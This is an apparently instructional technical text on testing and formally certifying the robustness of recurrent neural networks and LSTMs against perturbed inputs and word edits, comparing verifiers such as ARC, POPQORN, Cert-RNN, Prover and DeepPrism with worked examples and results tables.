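Deletions and insertions are harder to handle because they change the length of the text. Zhang and colleagues' method, ARC, lets the evaluator specify a list of edits and how often each may occur. It processes altered texts as a group when they begin the same way, so it doesn't have to run the network on each one separately.

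If an attacker can delete one of the first two words of "to the movie" and replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", there are nine possible texts, including the original. Deleting one word leaves either "to" or "the" before the last word. ARC computes the hidden state for each and encloses both in one interval. It then processes the last word once for the whole interval, using a box that contains the word and its substitutes. The text without a deletion has its own interval. The number of steps grows linearly with the length of the text.

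Deleting at most one value from the small network's input (0.4, 0.2) leaves three possible sequences. The final hidden state is 0.371 for the full sequence, 0.380 for the first value alone and 0.197 for the second value alone. The interval from 0.197 to 0.380 contains all three states and lies above zero, so neither deletion changes the answer. However, merging states into one interval can lose precision. If one group of texts leads to states between 1 and 2 and another to states between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12 and includes many states that no text in either group produces.

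### Compare the bounds with the exact answer

Zhang and colleagues also ran their LSTMs on every allowed version of each test sentence, which shows how far the attack and certificate results were from the true worst case. The table gives accuracy in percent on short film-review sentences. Each set allows up to two edits of each kind, and only common words such as "the" can be deleted. HotFlip training uses altered sentences found by HotFlip, and ARC training uses ARC's bounds.

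| Allowed edits | Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Exact | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, synonym | Ordinary | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| Delete, synonym | HotFlip | 84.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| Delete, synonym | ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Duplicate, synonym | Ordinary | 84.6 | 64.0 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| Duplicate, synonym | HotFlip | 82.5 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| Duplicate, synonym | ARC | 80.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
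| Delete, duplicate | Ordinary | 84.6 | 73.7 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
| Delete, duplicate | HotFlip | 84.4 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| Delete, duplicate | ARC | 82.6 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |

When HotFlip is the attack, the network trained with HotFlip looks more robust than the one trained with ARC for all three sets of edits. In the exact results, the ARC-trained network is more robust every time. The HotFlip-trained network had learned to resist HotFlip but still failed on other allowed edits. With duplicated words and synonyms, its accuracy under HotFlip was 13.9 points higher than in the exact results.

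Certified accuracy can also greatly understate robustness. The LSTM with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 4.6% for deletions and synonyms, but an exact accuracy of 68.9%. On long film reviews with up to two synonym replacements, a bidirectional LSTM trained with ASCC had a certified accuracy of 0% but an exact accuracy of 80.8%, higher than the 78.2% of the network trained with ARC.

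Both errors grew with the number of edits. For the network trained with ARC on duplicated words and synonyms, Zhang and colleagues varied the limit for each kind of edit:

| Limit for each kind of edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under HotFlip (%) | 71.2 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Exact (%) | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.9 | not computed | not computed |
| Certified (%) | 63.7 | 55.4 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 41.7 |

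With a limit of five, a sentence could have about 10^10 versions, too many to enumerate, so the evaluator knows only that the exact accuracy lies between 41.7% and 67.6%. Enumerating every version is still possible for short texts or a low limit, and it shows whether the attack's estimate or the certified bound is further from the exact accuracy in those cases.

### A vector radius doesn't count word changes

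Some certificates for text use a radius around each word's vector instead of a list of substitutes. Du and colleagues use Cert-RNN to certify an average l_∞ radius of 0.0080 for an LSTM that classifies film reviews. The network represents each word by 100 numbers from GloVe, a public set of word vectors. The result for each review is the smallest radius among its words, as in their one-frame tests on digits.

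The certificate covers a replacement only if another word lies within the certified radius. To check this, the evaluator computes the distance from each word w in the text to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary:

    d(w) = min over v ≠ w of max_j |e(v)_j − e(w)_j|

where e(v) is the vector of word v. If d(w) is larger than the certified radius for w, the certificate covers no replacement of that word. Otherwise, the evaluator should list the words within the radius, since those are the replacements proven safe. The calculation takes about a million subtractions per word for a vocabulary of 10,000. It should use the radius for each word in each review, because the average of 0.0080 may be too large for some reviews and too small for others.

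In 100 dimensions, even words that are close on most components are rarely within 0.0080 of each other on all of them. Du and colleagues assigned random vectors, with components between −0.1 and 0.1, to words missing from GloVe. For two such words, the chance of differing by at most 0.0080 is about 7.8% on a given component and below 10^−110 on all 100. GloVe vectors aren't random, so the evaluator has to compute the distances between them from the embedding table.

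Enlarging the radius until the l_∞ ball includes a word's synonyms can make the ball much larger than the box around those words. In the earlier example, a ball around (0.4, 0.1) needs a radius of 0.4 to include the substitute at (0.8, 0.5). The ball extends equally far in the opposite direction, so it is twice as wide as the box in each dimension and covers four times the area. With 100 components, the same doubling in every dimension would make the volume 2^100 times as large.

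Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 film-review sentences with up to three synonym replacements. They used ARC for the box and POPQORN for the ball, with a radius large enough to include the synonyms. On the network trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% of the sentences and POPQORN 22%, but POPQORN crashed on another 45%. On a network with ordinary training, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC only 5%, so the box method isn't always tighter. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes.

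### Altered text and state-space language models

These LSTM results date from 2016 to 2021 and come from classifiers that read whole words. They aren't evidence about state-space language models such as Mamba, which need their own tests. Current language models usually split text into tokens, which can be parts of words, so a typo can turn one token into several and shift the position of every later token. The evaluator should define the allowed edits at the character level, then run the edited text through the model's own tokeniser.

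Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is a suitable limit, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses it. With 26 letters and a space, a text of 200 characters has at most 10,627 neighbours at a distance of one edit, few enough to test them all on a small model. At a distance of two, there are tens of millions, so the evaluator needs to search for the worst one instead of testing them all.

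The recurrent state lets the evaluator do both tasks with less computation. If an edit first changes the 150th token, the states through the 149th token stay the same, so the evaluator can store them and rerun the model from the 150th. The evaluator can also move the same edit to earlier and later positions to see how long its effect lasts. In a hybrid such as Jamba, the attention layers can carry the effect forward as well, so the evaluator can't attribute a failure to the recurrent layers from this test alone.

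An evaluator comparing recurrent models with transformers should attack each model separately. *Elephant in the Room* found that texts altered by TextFooler worked less well on other models than texts altered by the other attacks it compared. If the test texts come from an attack on a transformer, a state-space model may look more robust only because nobody searched for its weaknesses.

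## Prove that no change within a radius alters the answer

An attack may miss failing inputs, so ruling them out requires a calculation that covers the whole perturbation set at once. Verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. If the bound is above zero for every wrong class, no input in the set changes the answer. The exact minimum margin is rarely feasible to compute, so verifiers typically derive the bound from a linear relaxation, as *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

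A variant of the small network shows how much the choice of bound matters. The update is still h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t) with the input (0.4, 0.2), but the output now depends on both hidden states, and the score

    s = h_2 − 0.5 h_1

has to stay positive. On the unchanged input, s is 0.181. Each input may change by up to 0.12.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method replaces every number with a range and pushes the ranges through the network, where y_2 is the pre-activation, the value inside the second tanh:

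    x_1 between 0.28 and 0.52,   x_2 between 0.08 and 0.32
    h_1 = tanh(x_1)              between 0.2729 and 0.4777
    y_2 = 0.5 h_1 + x_2          between 0.2165 and 0.5589
    h_2 = tanh(y_2)              between 0.2131 and 0.5071
    s ≥ 0.2131 − 0.5 × 0.4777 ≈ −0.026

The bound is negative, so the proof fails, even though the true minimum of s is about 0.070. Each range above is exact on its own, but the bound is too low because the last line combines the lowest h_2 with the highest h_1. The lowest h_2 requires x_1 = 0.28 and the highest h_1 requires x_1 = 0.52, so no single input produces both. Reducing h_1 and h_2 to separate ranges discards the fact that a high h_1 also raises h_2.

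*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) calls this the dependency problem, in which a quantity that appears twice in a formula can take a different value each time. It occurs at every step of a recurrent network, because each component of the new hidden state depends on the same components of the old one. In a linear network with two hidden units whose weight matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, every state returns to where it started after eight steps. But interval arithmetic can only use upright boxes, and the smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. The computed box is therefore 16 times as wide as the true set after eight steps, and 65,536 times as wide after 32.

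### Enclose each activation between two lines

POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues, avoids much of this error by carrying linear formulas instead of ranges. It still needs a range from l to u for each pre-activation y, and uses it to choose two lines that enclose tanh on that range:

    α_L y + β_L  ≤  tanh(y)  ≤  α_U y + β_U     for l ≤ y ≤ u

The shape of tanh determines which lines bound it. Where y is positive, the curve bends downwards, so the chord between the two endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where y is negative, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the range includes zero, neither a chord nor an arbitrary tangent is always a valid bound. A valid upper line then starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve to the right of zero, or joins the endpoints if it would touch beyond u. The lower line follows the same construction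 in reverse, starting at the right endpoint and touching the curve to the left of zero, or joining the endpoints if it would touch beyond the left one.

Wider ranges leave more space between the lines. The proof has to cover every value in that space, including values tanh never takes, so the method loses precision.

### Substitute backwards through time

Suppose the score is F = v·h_T + c, where v is a row of output weights. To bound F from below, the verifier replaces each component of h_T with one of its two lines. A component with a positive coefficient gets its lower line. A component with a negative coefficient gets its upper line, because overestimating it makes F smaller. The result is linear in y_T, and therefore in h_(T-1) and x_T, so the verifier can repeat the step on h_(T-1):

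    start:                a_T = v
    for t = T, ..., 1:    where a_t ≥ 0:  λ_t = α_L,  δ_t = β_L
                          where a_t < 0:  λ_t = α_U,  δ_t = β_U
                          Λ_t = a_t ⊙ λ_t
                          a_(t-1) = Λ_t W

The recursion has the same form as the backward pass of a gradient attack, with the slopes of the lines in place of the derivatives of tanh. A derivative describes the curve at a single point, whereas the lines hold over the whole range. When the recursion reaches the first step, the bound depends only on the inputs:

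    F ≥ a_0·h_0 + c + Σ_t ( Λ_t U x'_t + Λ_t b + a_t·δ_t )

It remains to find the worst inputs x'_t. Since the bound is linear, the minimum over all changes of size at most ε per frame has an exact formula:

    smallest value of Λ_t U x'_t  =  Λ_t U x_t − ε ‖Λ_t U‖_q,   with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the norm that limits the change and q is its dual norm. For an l_∞ limit, the worst change moves every component by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the bound by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, their l_1 norm. For an l_1 limit, the worst change applies all of ε to the component whose coefficient is largest in absolute value, which gives the l_∞ norm. The l_2 norm is its own dual. Swapping the upper and lower lines and adding the norm term instead of subtracting it gives an upper bound on F.

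The verifier finds the ranges for the pre-activations in the same way. It starts with y_1, whose range follows directly from the inputs. It then treats each component of y_2 as an output and substitutes backwards, and does the same for each later frame. T frames therefore need about T²/2 backward steps in total (10 for four frames, 105 for 14).

### The certificate for the small network

Both pre-activations in the example are positive throughout, so the lower line for h_2 is the chord between its endpoints. The slope is (0.5071 − 0.2131)/(0.5589 − 0.2165) ≈ 0.8586, which gives

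    h_2 ≥ 0.8586 y_2 + 0.0273
        = 0.8586 (0.5 h_1 + x_2) + 0.0273
        = 0.4293 h_1 + 0.8586 x_2 + 0.0273

Subtracting 0.5 h_1 combines the two terms in h_1:

    s ≥ −0.0707 h_1 + 0.8586 x_2 + 0.0273

This is the step that interval arithmetic can't take. Raising h_1 by 0.1 costs 0.05 directly but returns about 0.043 through h_2, so the net effect is small. The remaining coefficient is negative, so h_1 needs an upper line. The tangent to tanh at x_1 = 0.52 gives h_1 ≤ 0.7718 x_1 + 0.0764, and therefore

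    s ≥ −0.0546 x_1 + 0.8586 x_2 + 0.0219

At the original input, the right-hand side is 0.1718. The worst change lowers it by 0.12 × (0.0546 + 0.8586) ≈ 0.1096, which leaves s ≥ 0.062. The bound is positive, so no change of up to 0.12 per input alters the answer.

The true minimum of s is easy to find here because s always rises with x_2 and falls as h_1 rises. It occurs at the input (0.52, 0.08), where s = tanh(0.3189) − 0.2389 ≈ 0.070. The lower bound from the lines is therefore about 0.008 too low, compared with 0.095 for the intervals.

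The same error can also occur when a verifier compares classes. Ko and colleagues certify an input if the lower bound on the correct class's score is at least as high as the upper bound on every other class's score. Suppose h_2 and 0.5 h_1 are the scores of two classes. The best lower bound on the first is 0.213 and the best upper bound on the second is 0.239, so the comparison fails even though both bounds are as tight as possible. The verifier can avoid this by starting the backward recursion from the difference between the two classes' output weights, which keeps the shared terms. This takes one backward pass per wrong class.

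### Search for the largest certified radius

The lines depend on the ranges, and the ranges depend on ε, so there is no formula for the largest radius that can be certified. Ko and colleagues use binary search instead. They compute the bounds at a starting radius, raise the radius if the proof succeeds, lower it if the proof fails, and stop when the remaining interval is small enough. Every radius at which the proof succeeds is certified, so stopping early gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid.

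For the small network, the search gives about 0.105 with intervals and 0.177 with lines. The answer first flips at about 0.193.

### What success and failure mean

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has a failing change in the perturbation set. It is complete if it can certify every input that has none. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. Intervals couldn't certify the small network at a radius of 0.12, and the lines can't certify it between 0.177 and 0.193, although the network is safe at all of these radii. A failed proof should therefore count as "unknown", because only a concrete failing input shows that the network isn't robust.

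The soundness proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that methods based on bounding lines, when applied to a sum, reduce to interval arithmetic in whatever order the verifier uses. It concludes that these methods aren't sound for deployed networks in general. A margin of 0.062 is far larger than ordinary rounding errors in a two-step network. The risk is greater when a binary search stops at a margin barely above zero, or when the deployed network runs at lower precision than the verified one. The evaluator can guard against small rounding errors by requiring the bound to exceed a positive tolerance instead of zero.

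### POPQORN's results on digits

Ko and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs and LSTMs to classify handwritten digits cut into 4, 7 or 14 frames. For each network, they compared POPQORN's certified radius with a CLEVER estimate and with the radius found by a minimum-distortion attack adapted to sequences. The table gives the averages for the vanilla RNNs, with every frame allowed to change and the changes bounded in the l_∞ norm.

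| Frames | Hidden units | Certified | CLEVER estimate | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.0219 | 0.1099 | 0.2957 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.0243 | 0.1405 | 0.3537 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 64 | 0.0131 | 0.1013 | 0.2660 | 20.3 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| 14 | 64 | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 | 37.6 |

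The average minimum adversarial perturbation lies between the certified and attack columns, which differ by a factor of at least 13. The gap grows with the number of frames, probably mostly because the proof gives a looser bound. The rows are comparable because, in the l_∞ norm, a given radius allows the same altered images however many frames they are cut into. From 4 to 14 frames, the certified radius of the networks with 32 units fell by more than half, while the attack radius rose slightly. If the networks with 14 frames were half as robust, the attack should have found smaller perturbations, unless it became weaker on longer sequences.

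Some of the gap is due to loose bounds, as results from another method confirm. On a vanilla RNN with two frames and 32 units, Du and colleagues certified a radius on average 1.86 times POPQORN's.

The gap is narrower in the other norms. For the network with 4 frames and 32 units, the attack radius is 6.8 times the certified radius in the l_2 norm and 4.9 times in the l_1 norm. Some of the CLEVER estimates in the l_1 norm appear too high. For the network with 14 frames and 32 units, the average CLEVER estimate is 1.93, but the attack succeeded with an average change of 1.63. If both averages cover the same images, the estimate must have exceeded the minimum adversarial perturbation on at least one of them. The average estimate was higher than the attack's average change for all four vanilla RNNs with 7 or 14 frames.

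These proofs took considerable computation at the time. LSTMs need more complicated bounds because their gates multiply signals together. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 samples for LSTMs took about 4 hours with 4 frames and a day with 14. The remaining experiments could finish in about 10 hours on a single processor.

### Which frames matter

The linear bound also shows how much each frame contributes to the worst case. In the small network, the coefficient is 0.0546 for the first input and 0.8586 for the second, so the second accounts for nearly all of the worst-case change. To certify a single frame, the verifier sets ε to zero for all the others, recomputes the ranges and searches again for the largest radius.

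Ko and colleagues did this for LSTMs that recognise digits from pen movements, where each frame gives the pen's displacement from the previous point. In a drawing of a "1", later points tended to have larger certified radii than earlier ones, except that the starting point also had a fairly large radius. They explain that moving a point shifts only the points after it, so late points have less influence on the overall shape. In a drawing of a "4", two of the most sensitive points were near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second.

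They also certified one word at a time in questions that an LSTM classified by expected answer type. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location.

These patterns are plausible, but a small certified radius can mean either that a frame is sensitive or that the proof is loose there. A change to an early frame passes through more relaxed activations before it reaches the output, so its bound tends to be looser. That alone could make early pen movements look more sensitive than late ones, although it can't explain the large radius at the start of the "1". Attacking each frame separately would help distinguish these explanations. If a frame has a small certified radius but the attack succeeds only with a large change, the frame's sensitivity remains unproven.

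The evidence from words is even weaker. A few examples can't establish that the radii identify important words, because three words picked at random from a ten-word question would include the key word 30% of the time.

### Split a range when the proof fails

When the bound is too loose, the verifier can split one of the ranges in two and prove each part separately. Every altered input falls into at least one part, so the original input is safe if both proofs succeed. The lines fit more tightly over each narrower range. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the overestimate shrinks as the input range narrows, so combining the results for the two parts gives a tighter bound than analyzing the whole range.

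At a radius of 0.18, the lines give a lower bound of −0.003 for the small network and the proof fails. Splitting the range of the first pre-activation at 0.4 gives two problems:

    y_1 between 0.22 and 0.40:   s ≥ 0.009
    y_1 between 0.40 and 0.58:   s ≥ 0.005

Both bounds are positive, so the input is safe at a radius of 0.18. Splitting the same range at 0.4 also lets interval arithmetic prove the input safe at a radius of 0.12. The lower bounds for the two halves rise to 0.023 and 0.025, because the calculation for each half no longer combines a very low h_1 with a very high one.

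If the proof still fails on a part, the verifier can split that part again. This method is branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes as the state of the art for tightening such proofs. It can also find an actual input within the radius that changes the answer, which proves that the network is not robust at that radius.

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong apply splitting to vanilla RNNs, starting from POPQORN's bounds. If a neuron's pre-activation range includes zero, they split the range there. Each neuron is one hidden unit at one time step, so splitting its range changes the bounds at every later step.

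How much splitting helps depends on the activation function. Between −1 and 1, POPQORN-style lines around ReLU are 0.5 apart, and splitting at zero makes them exact on both parts. For tanh on the same range, the split reduces the vertical gap between parallel lines only from 0.109 to 0.082. Zero is not generally the best place to split tanh, and Lin and Hong choose the split point more carefully in their LSTM experiments.

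Splitting only ranges that include zero misses some useful splits. At a radius of 0.18, neither pre-activation in the small network can reach zero, so the rule finds nothing to split and returns "unknown", although splitting at 0.4 completes the proof.

The choice of neuron to split also matters. Lin and Hong estimate each hidden value's contribution to the class score with SHAP, a method for attributing a network's output to its parts. They keep the five highest-ranked neurons and split the earliest ones first. In their example, which uses invented numbers, the correct class's score is at least 0.18 and a wrong class's score is at most 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting one neuron at the first step produces two branches, with bounds of 0.23 for the correct class and 0.19 for the wrong class in one, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The proof now succeeds in both branches without splitting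 a second uncertain neuron at the next step.

### Why longer sequences defeat a fixed budget

Lin and Hong tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, by reshaping each image into a sequence of 8 to 32 frames. For each of 50 images, they raised the per-frame l_2 radius from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the plain method failed, then tried splitting at that radius. The table shows how many of the failed proofs succeeded with splitting.

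| Steps | tanh, 16 units | tanh, 64 units | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 24 of 43 | 32 of 50 |
| 12 | 34 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 16 of 47 | 26 of 50 |
| 24 | 21 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| 32 | 16 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

With tanh and 16 units, splitting recovered 35 of 50 failed proofs at 8 steps but only 16 of 50 at 32 steps. These counts are not certified accuracy. Each recovered proof extends the certified radius by 0.001, and the test doesn't measure how much further it could go. The 50 images may also include some that the network misclassifies, and for those a proof only guarantees that the wrong answer stays the same.

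The decline with length follows from the limit on splitting. Lin and Hong allow at most 31 splits, enough to split five neurons in every combination (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31). A network with 16 units has 128 neurons when unrolled over 8 steps and 512 when unrolled over 32, so five neurons are about 4% of the total at 8 steps and 1% at 32.

Suppose one neuron at each step adds 0.01 to the error of the final bound, splitting a neuron removes its error completely, and the proof can tolerate a total error of 0.05. Over 8 steps, splitting five neurons leaves an error of 0.03, and the proof succeeds. Over 32 steps, the same five splits leave 0.27. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 27 splits along every branch, or about 134 million branches in the worst case. In real networks, the errors are unequal, and those from early steps can grow as they pass through the recurrent weights.

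Each split also takes more computation on a longer sequence, because the verifier has to recompute the bounds for all later steps in both branches. Splitting was slower than the plain method in every setting, and it added more time for tanh than for ReLU.

The share of failed proofs that splitting recovers depends on more than sequence length. For the ReLU networks with 16 units, splitting recovered about a third of them at 12, 24 and 32 steps alike. For tanh networks with 16 units, tested on digits recorded as pen strokes, it recovered 30 of 50 at 30 steps, more than on the photographs at 24 steps. The number fell to 16 at 45 steps. Lin and Hong didn't attack the remaining images, so some of them may have a real failing input at the radius tested, in which case more splits wouldn't help.

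A better choice of splits could tighten the bounds further within the same budget. SHAP ranks neurons by their effect on the class score, but a neuron with a large effect can already have a tight relaxation, so splitting it gains little. *Closing the Loop* (2026) ranks splits by the gradient of the bound itself, which is closer to what the verifier needs to improve. The method is for control systems in which a neural network repeatedly steers a physical process, where error builds up over time as it does in recurrent networks. It can split the range of the system's state at any step as well as the range of a neuron, and splitting a state tightens every later calculation that uses it.

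Better ranking only delays the problem, since the number of branches can still double with every split. For very long sequences, it may be more practical to bound how fast a perturbation's effect decays, which doesn't require unrolling the network.

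## Certify LSTMs and GRUs, and judge how tight the proof is

The nonlinear function in a vanilla RNN is usually tanh, and a verifier can bound its curve between two lines. LSTMs and GRUs also multiply gates by other values. A change to the input can alter both factors of the product, so the verifier has to bound a surface between two planes. The choice of planes strongly affects how much it can prove.

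### Why products are harder

An LSTM unit computes three products at every step: the forget gate times the old cell state, the input gate times the new content, and the output gate times the tanh of the new cell state. A network with 32 units running over 7 frames therefore has 672 products to enclose.

The last two products have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). Near y = 0, the surface is a saddle, curving upwards along one diagonal and downwards along the other. A tangent plane to a saddle also cuts through it, so the usual bounds for tanh (a chord on one side and a tangent on the other) don't work here. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the best bounding planes have no closed form.

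Some error is unavoidable. Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. The upper plane must be at least as high as the surface at the corners (l_x, l_y) and (u_x, u_y), and the lower plane can't be higher than the surface at the other two corners. The centre of the rectangle is halfway between both pairs, so

    gap at the centre ≥ 0.5 (σ(u_x) − σ(l_x)) (tanh(u_y) − tanh(l_y))

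If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the gap is at least 0.352. Halving both ranges cuts this minimum to about a quarter. Wider ranges increase the gap, and the error from one step widens the ranges at the next. For the forget gate, the cell state replaces tanh(y) in the formula. The cell state can go outside −1 to 1, so this gap can keep growing with the length of the sequence.

GRUs involve the same kinds of surface as LSTMs, since 1 − σ(x) equals σ(−x). Rewriting the last line of the GRU update as h_t = h_(t-1) + z_t ⊙ (n_t − h_(t-1)) gives the same function with one product instead of two, which can reduce the relaxation error.

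### Choose the planes

POPQORN finds its planes by gradient-based optimisation for each product, which is slow. Cert-RNN, the method of Du and colleagues, uses formulas instead. It describes each value by a zonotope, which is a centre plus multiples of error terms that each range from −1 to 1. Several values can share an error term. For the small network in the previous section, with changes of up to 0.12, the zonotope is

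    h_1 = 0.378 + 0.102 e_1 + 0.002 e_3
    h_2 = 0.366 + 0.044 e_1 + 0.103 e_2 + 0.001 e_3 + 0.005 e_4

The terms e_1 and e_2 are the changes to the two inputs, while e_3 and e_4 cover the error from relaxing tanh. In the score h_2 − 0.5 h_1, the e_1 terms nearly cancel, and the lower bound is 0.062, the same as with POPQORN's lines. POPQORN's linear formulas also keep shared terms such as e_1. Du and colleagues attribute POPQORN's looser bounds to interval arithmetic that ignores these terms, but the difference probably comes from where the two methods place their lines and planes.

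Cert-RNN bounds a product between two parallel planes and adds one new error term to cover the gap between them. The formulas for σ(x)·tanh(y) cover nine cases, depending on the signs of the ranges of x and y. When both ranges run from −1 to 1, the planes are 0.381y ± 0.182. A coarser version relaxes the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately, which is faster but lets the errors add up.

Prover, a verifier by Ryou and colleagues, finds the planes by linear programming. It samples points in the rectangle and finds the lower plane that stays below the surface at every sample and minimizes the total vertical distance to the surface at those points. It finds the upper plane in the same way, keeping it above the surface. A plane can still cross the surface between samples, so Prover computes the largest violation and shifts the plane by that amount. By Fermat's theorem, the largest violation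 must occur at a corner, at a point on an edge where the difference between the plane and the surface has zero slope along that edge, or at an interior point where the difference has zero slope in both directions.

If the samples were only the four corners of the example rectangle, the linear program could return 0.176 + 0.381y as the upper plane. This plane passes 0.006 below the surface near (1, 0.85). Shifting it up by that amount gives 0.182 + 0.381y, which is Cert-RNN's upper plane. With many samples, the program finds a plane close to 0.176 + 0.131x + 0.25y, which needs almost no shift.

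Slanted planes can also allow values that the function never takes. Between −1 and 1, Cert-RNN's upper line for tanh is 0.762y + 0.082, which reaches 0.843 at y = 1, although tanh(1) is 0.762. These errors grow as the ranges widen, which is a problem when every frame can change. RNN-Guard, from Zhang and colleagues, therefore keeps two zonotopes for the same values and uses the tighter of their bounds. For example, if one zonotope uses the slanted lines and the other a flat box, the upper bound drops to 0.762. Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 2.18 times as high as with a single zonotope, at the same time complexity. RNN-Guard also handles GRUs, which Du and colleagues left to future work, but only the version that applies the reset gate after multiplying by W_n.

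DeepPrism, introduced by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, fits both planes in a single linear program. It minimises

    0.674 × (gap at the centre) + 0.326 × (steepness of the two planes)

The volume between the planes is the gap at the centre times the area of the rectangle. Steepness, which stands in for surface area, is the sum of the height differences between each plane's corners and its centre. Lin and colleagues argue that Prover loses precision by fitting each plane without regard to the other. However, every term in their objective depends on only one plane, so fitting the planes separately would give the same result. The volume term alone would also give the same gap as Prover with many samples, so what DeepPrism adds is the penalty on steepness.

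The table shows the gap that each method leaves at the centre of the example rectangle, calculated from the published formulas.

| Choice of planes | Gap at the centre |
|---|---|
| Flat planes at the highest and lowest values | 1.114 |
| Cert-RNN, coarse version | 0.434 |
| Cert-RNN | 0.363 |
| Prover, with many samples | 0.352 |
| DeepPrism | 0.497 |

DeepPrism has a wider gap than Prover for each product, yet DeepPrism certified more inputs in the experiments described below. One plausible reason is that backward substitution multiplies the error from earlier steps by the slopes of the planes, so flatter planes carry less of that error forward. A small gap for each product therefore doesn't guarantee a tight bound on the final answer.

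### Cert-RNN against POPQORN

Du and colleagues compared the two methods on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, allowing changes to one frame at a time. The table shows the average certified radius in the l_∞ norm and the running time in minutes for networks with 32 units.

| Frames | POPQORN radius | POPQORN time | Cert-RNN radius | Cert-RNN time | Coarse radius | Coarse time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
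| 1 | 0.0152 | 46.78 | 0.0187 | 2.66 | 0.0132 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 150.00 | 0.0176 | 8.42 | 0.0132 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 551.70 | 0.0095 | 29.24 | 0.0071 | 7.61 |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 1,522.77 | 0.0056 | 90.99 | 0.0031 | 20.82 |

Cert-RNN was about 17 to 19 times as fast as POPQORN at every sequence length, but its advantage in precision varied. Its radius was 23% larger than POPQORN's with one frame but only 2% to 4% larger with four or seven frames, so its main benefit for longer sequences is speed. The one-frame network reads the whole image in a single step, so its result doesn't show how errors build up over time.

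The coarse version loses more on longer sequences. Its radius was 71% of Cert-RNN's with one frame and 55% with seven.

The choice of architecture can also make a proof looser. On film reviews, Cert-RNN certified an average radius of 0.0207 for the vanilla RNN but only 0.0080 for the LSTM. Du and colleagues suspect that the multiplications in the LSTM amplify the relaxation error. If so, the smaller radius isn't evidence that the LSTM is less robust.

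### RNN-Guard, Prover and DeepPrism on the same networks

Lin and colleagues ran three of the verifiers on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, with an l_∞ radius of 0.012. They drew 100 test images for each experiment and skipped any that the network misclassified. They counted a proof as failed if it took more than 120 seconds. The table shows how many of the 100 images each method verified using one pair of planes per product. A network with several layers feeds the hidden states of one LSTM into the next.

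| Frames | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism verified the most images in every row, but its lead over Prover varied a lot. With 4 frames and one layer, the lead was 38 points for 32 units and 7 points for 64 units. For that 32-unit network, the average running time was 1.79 for DeepPrism, 1.47 for Prover and 5.84 for RNN-Guard, presumably in seconds per image.

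DeepPrism's lead over Prover almost disappeared on speech. On recordings of spoken digits, with perturbations 80 decibels quieter than the signal, DeepPrism verified 72% and Prover 70%. On a larger set of spoken commands, the two methods never differed by more than two points. Lin and colleagues searched for the weight that gave the best average margin and chose 0.674, but they don't say whether they used separate data for the search. If they tuned the weight on the digit images, those results could overstate the improvement.

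### Combine several planes

Ryou and colleagues noticed that the planes with the smallest gap aren't always the best for proving a particular answer. They illustrate this with a single LSTM cell whose input lies between −1.2 and 1.2. The true minimum margin is about 0.10, but the best single planes give a lower bound of −0.11, so the proof fails.

Their solution is to compute several valid planes for each product and take a weighted average. They divide the rectangle into regions and fit a plane to samples from each one. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin. Every step gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive. Unlike splitting, this method needs only one proof for the whole perturbation set.

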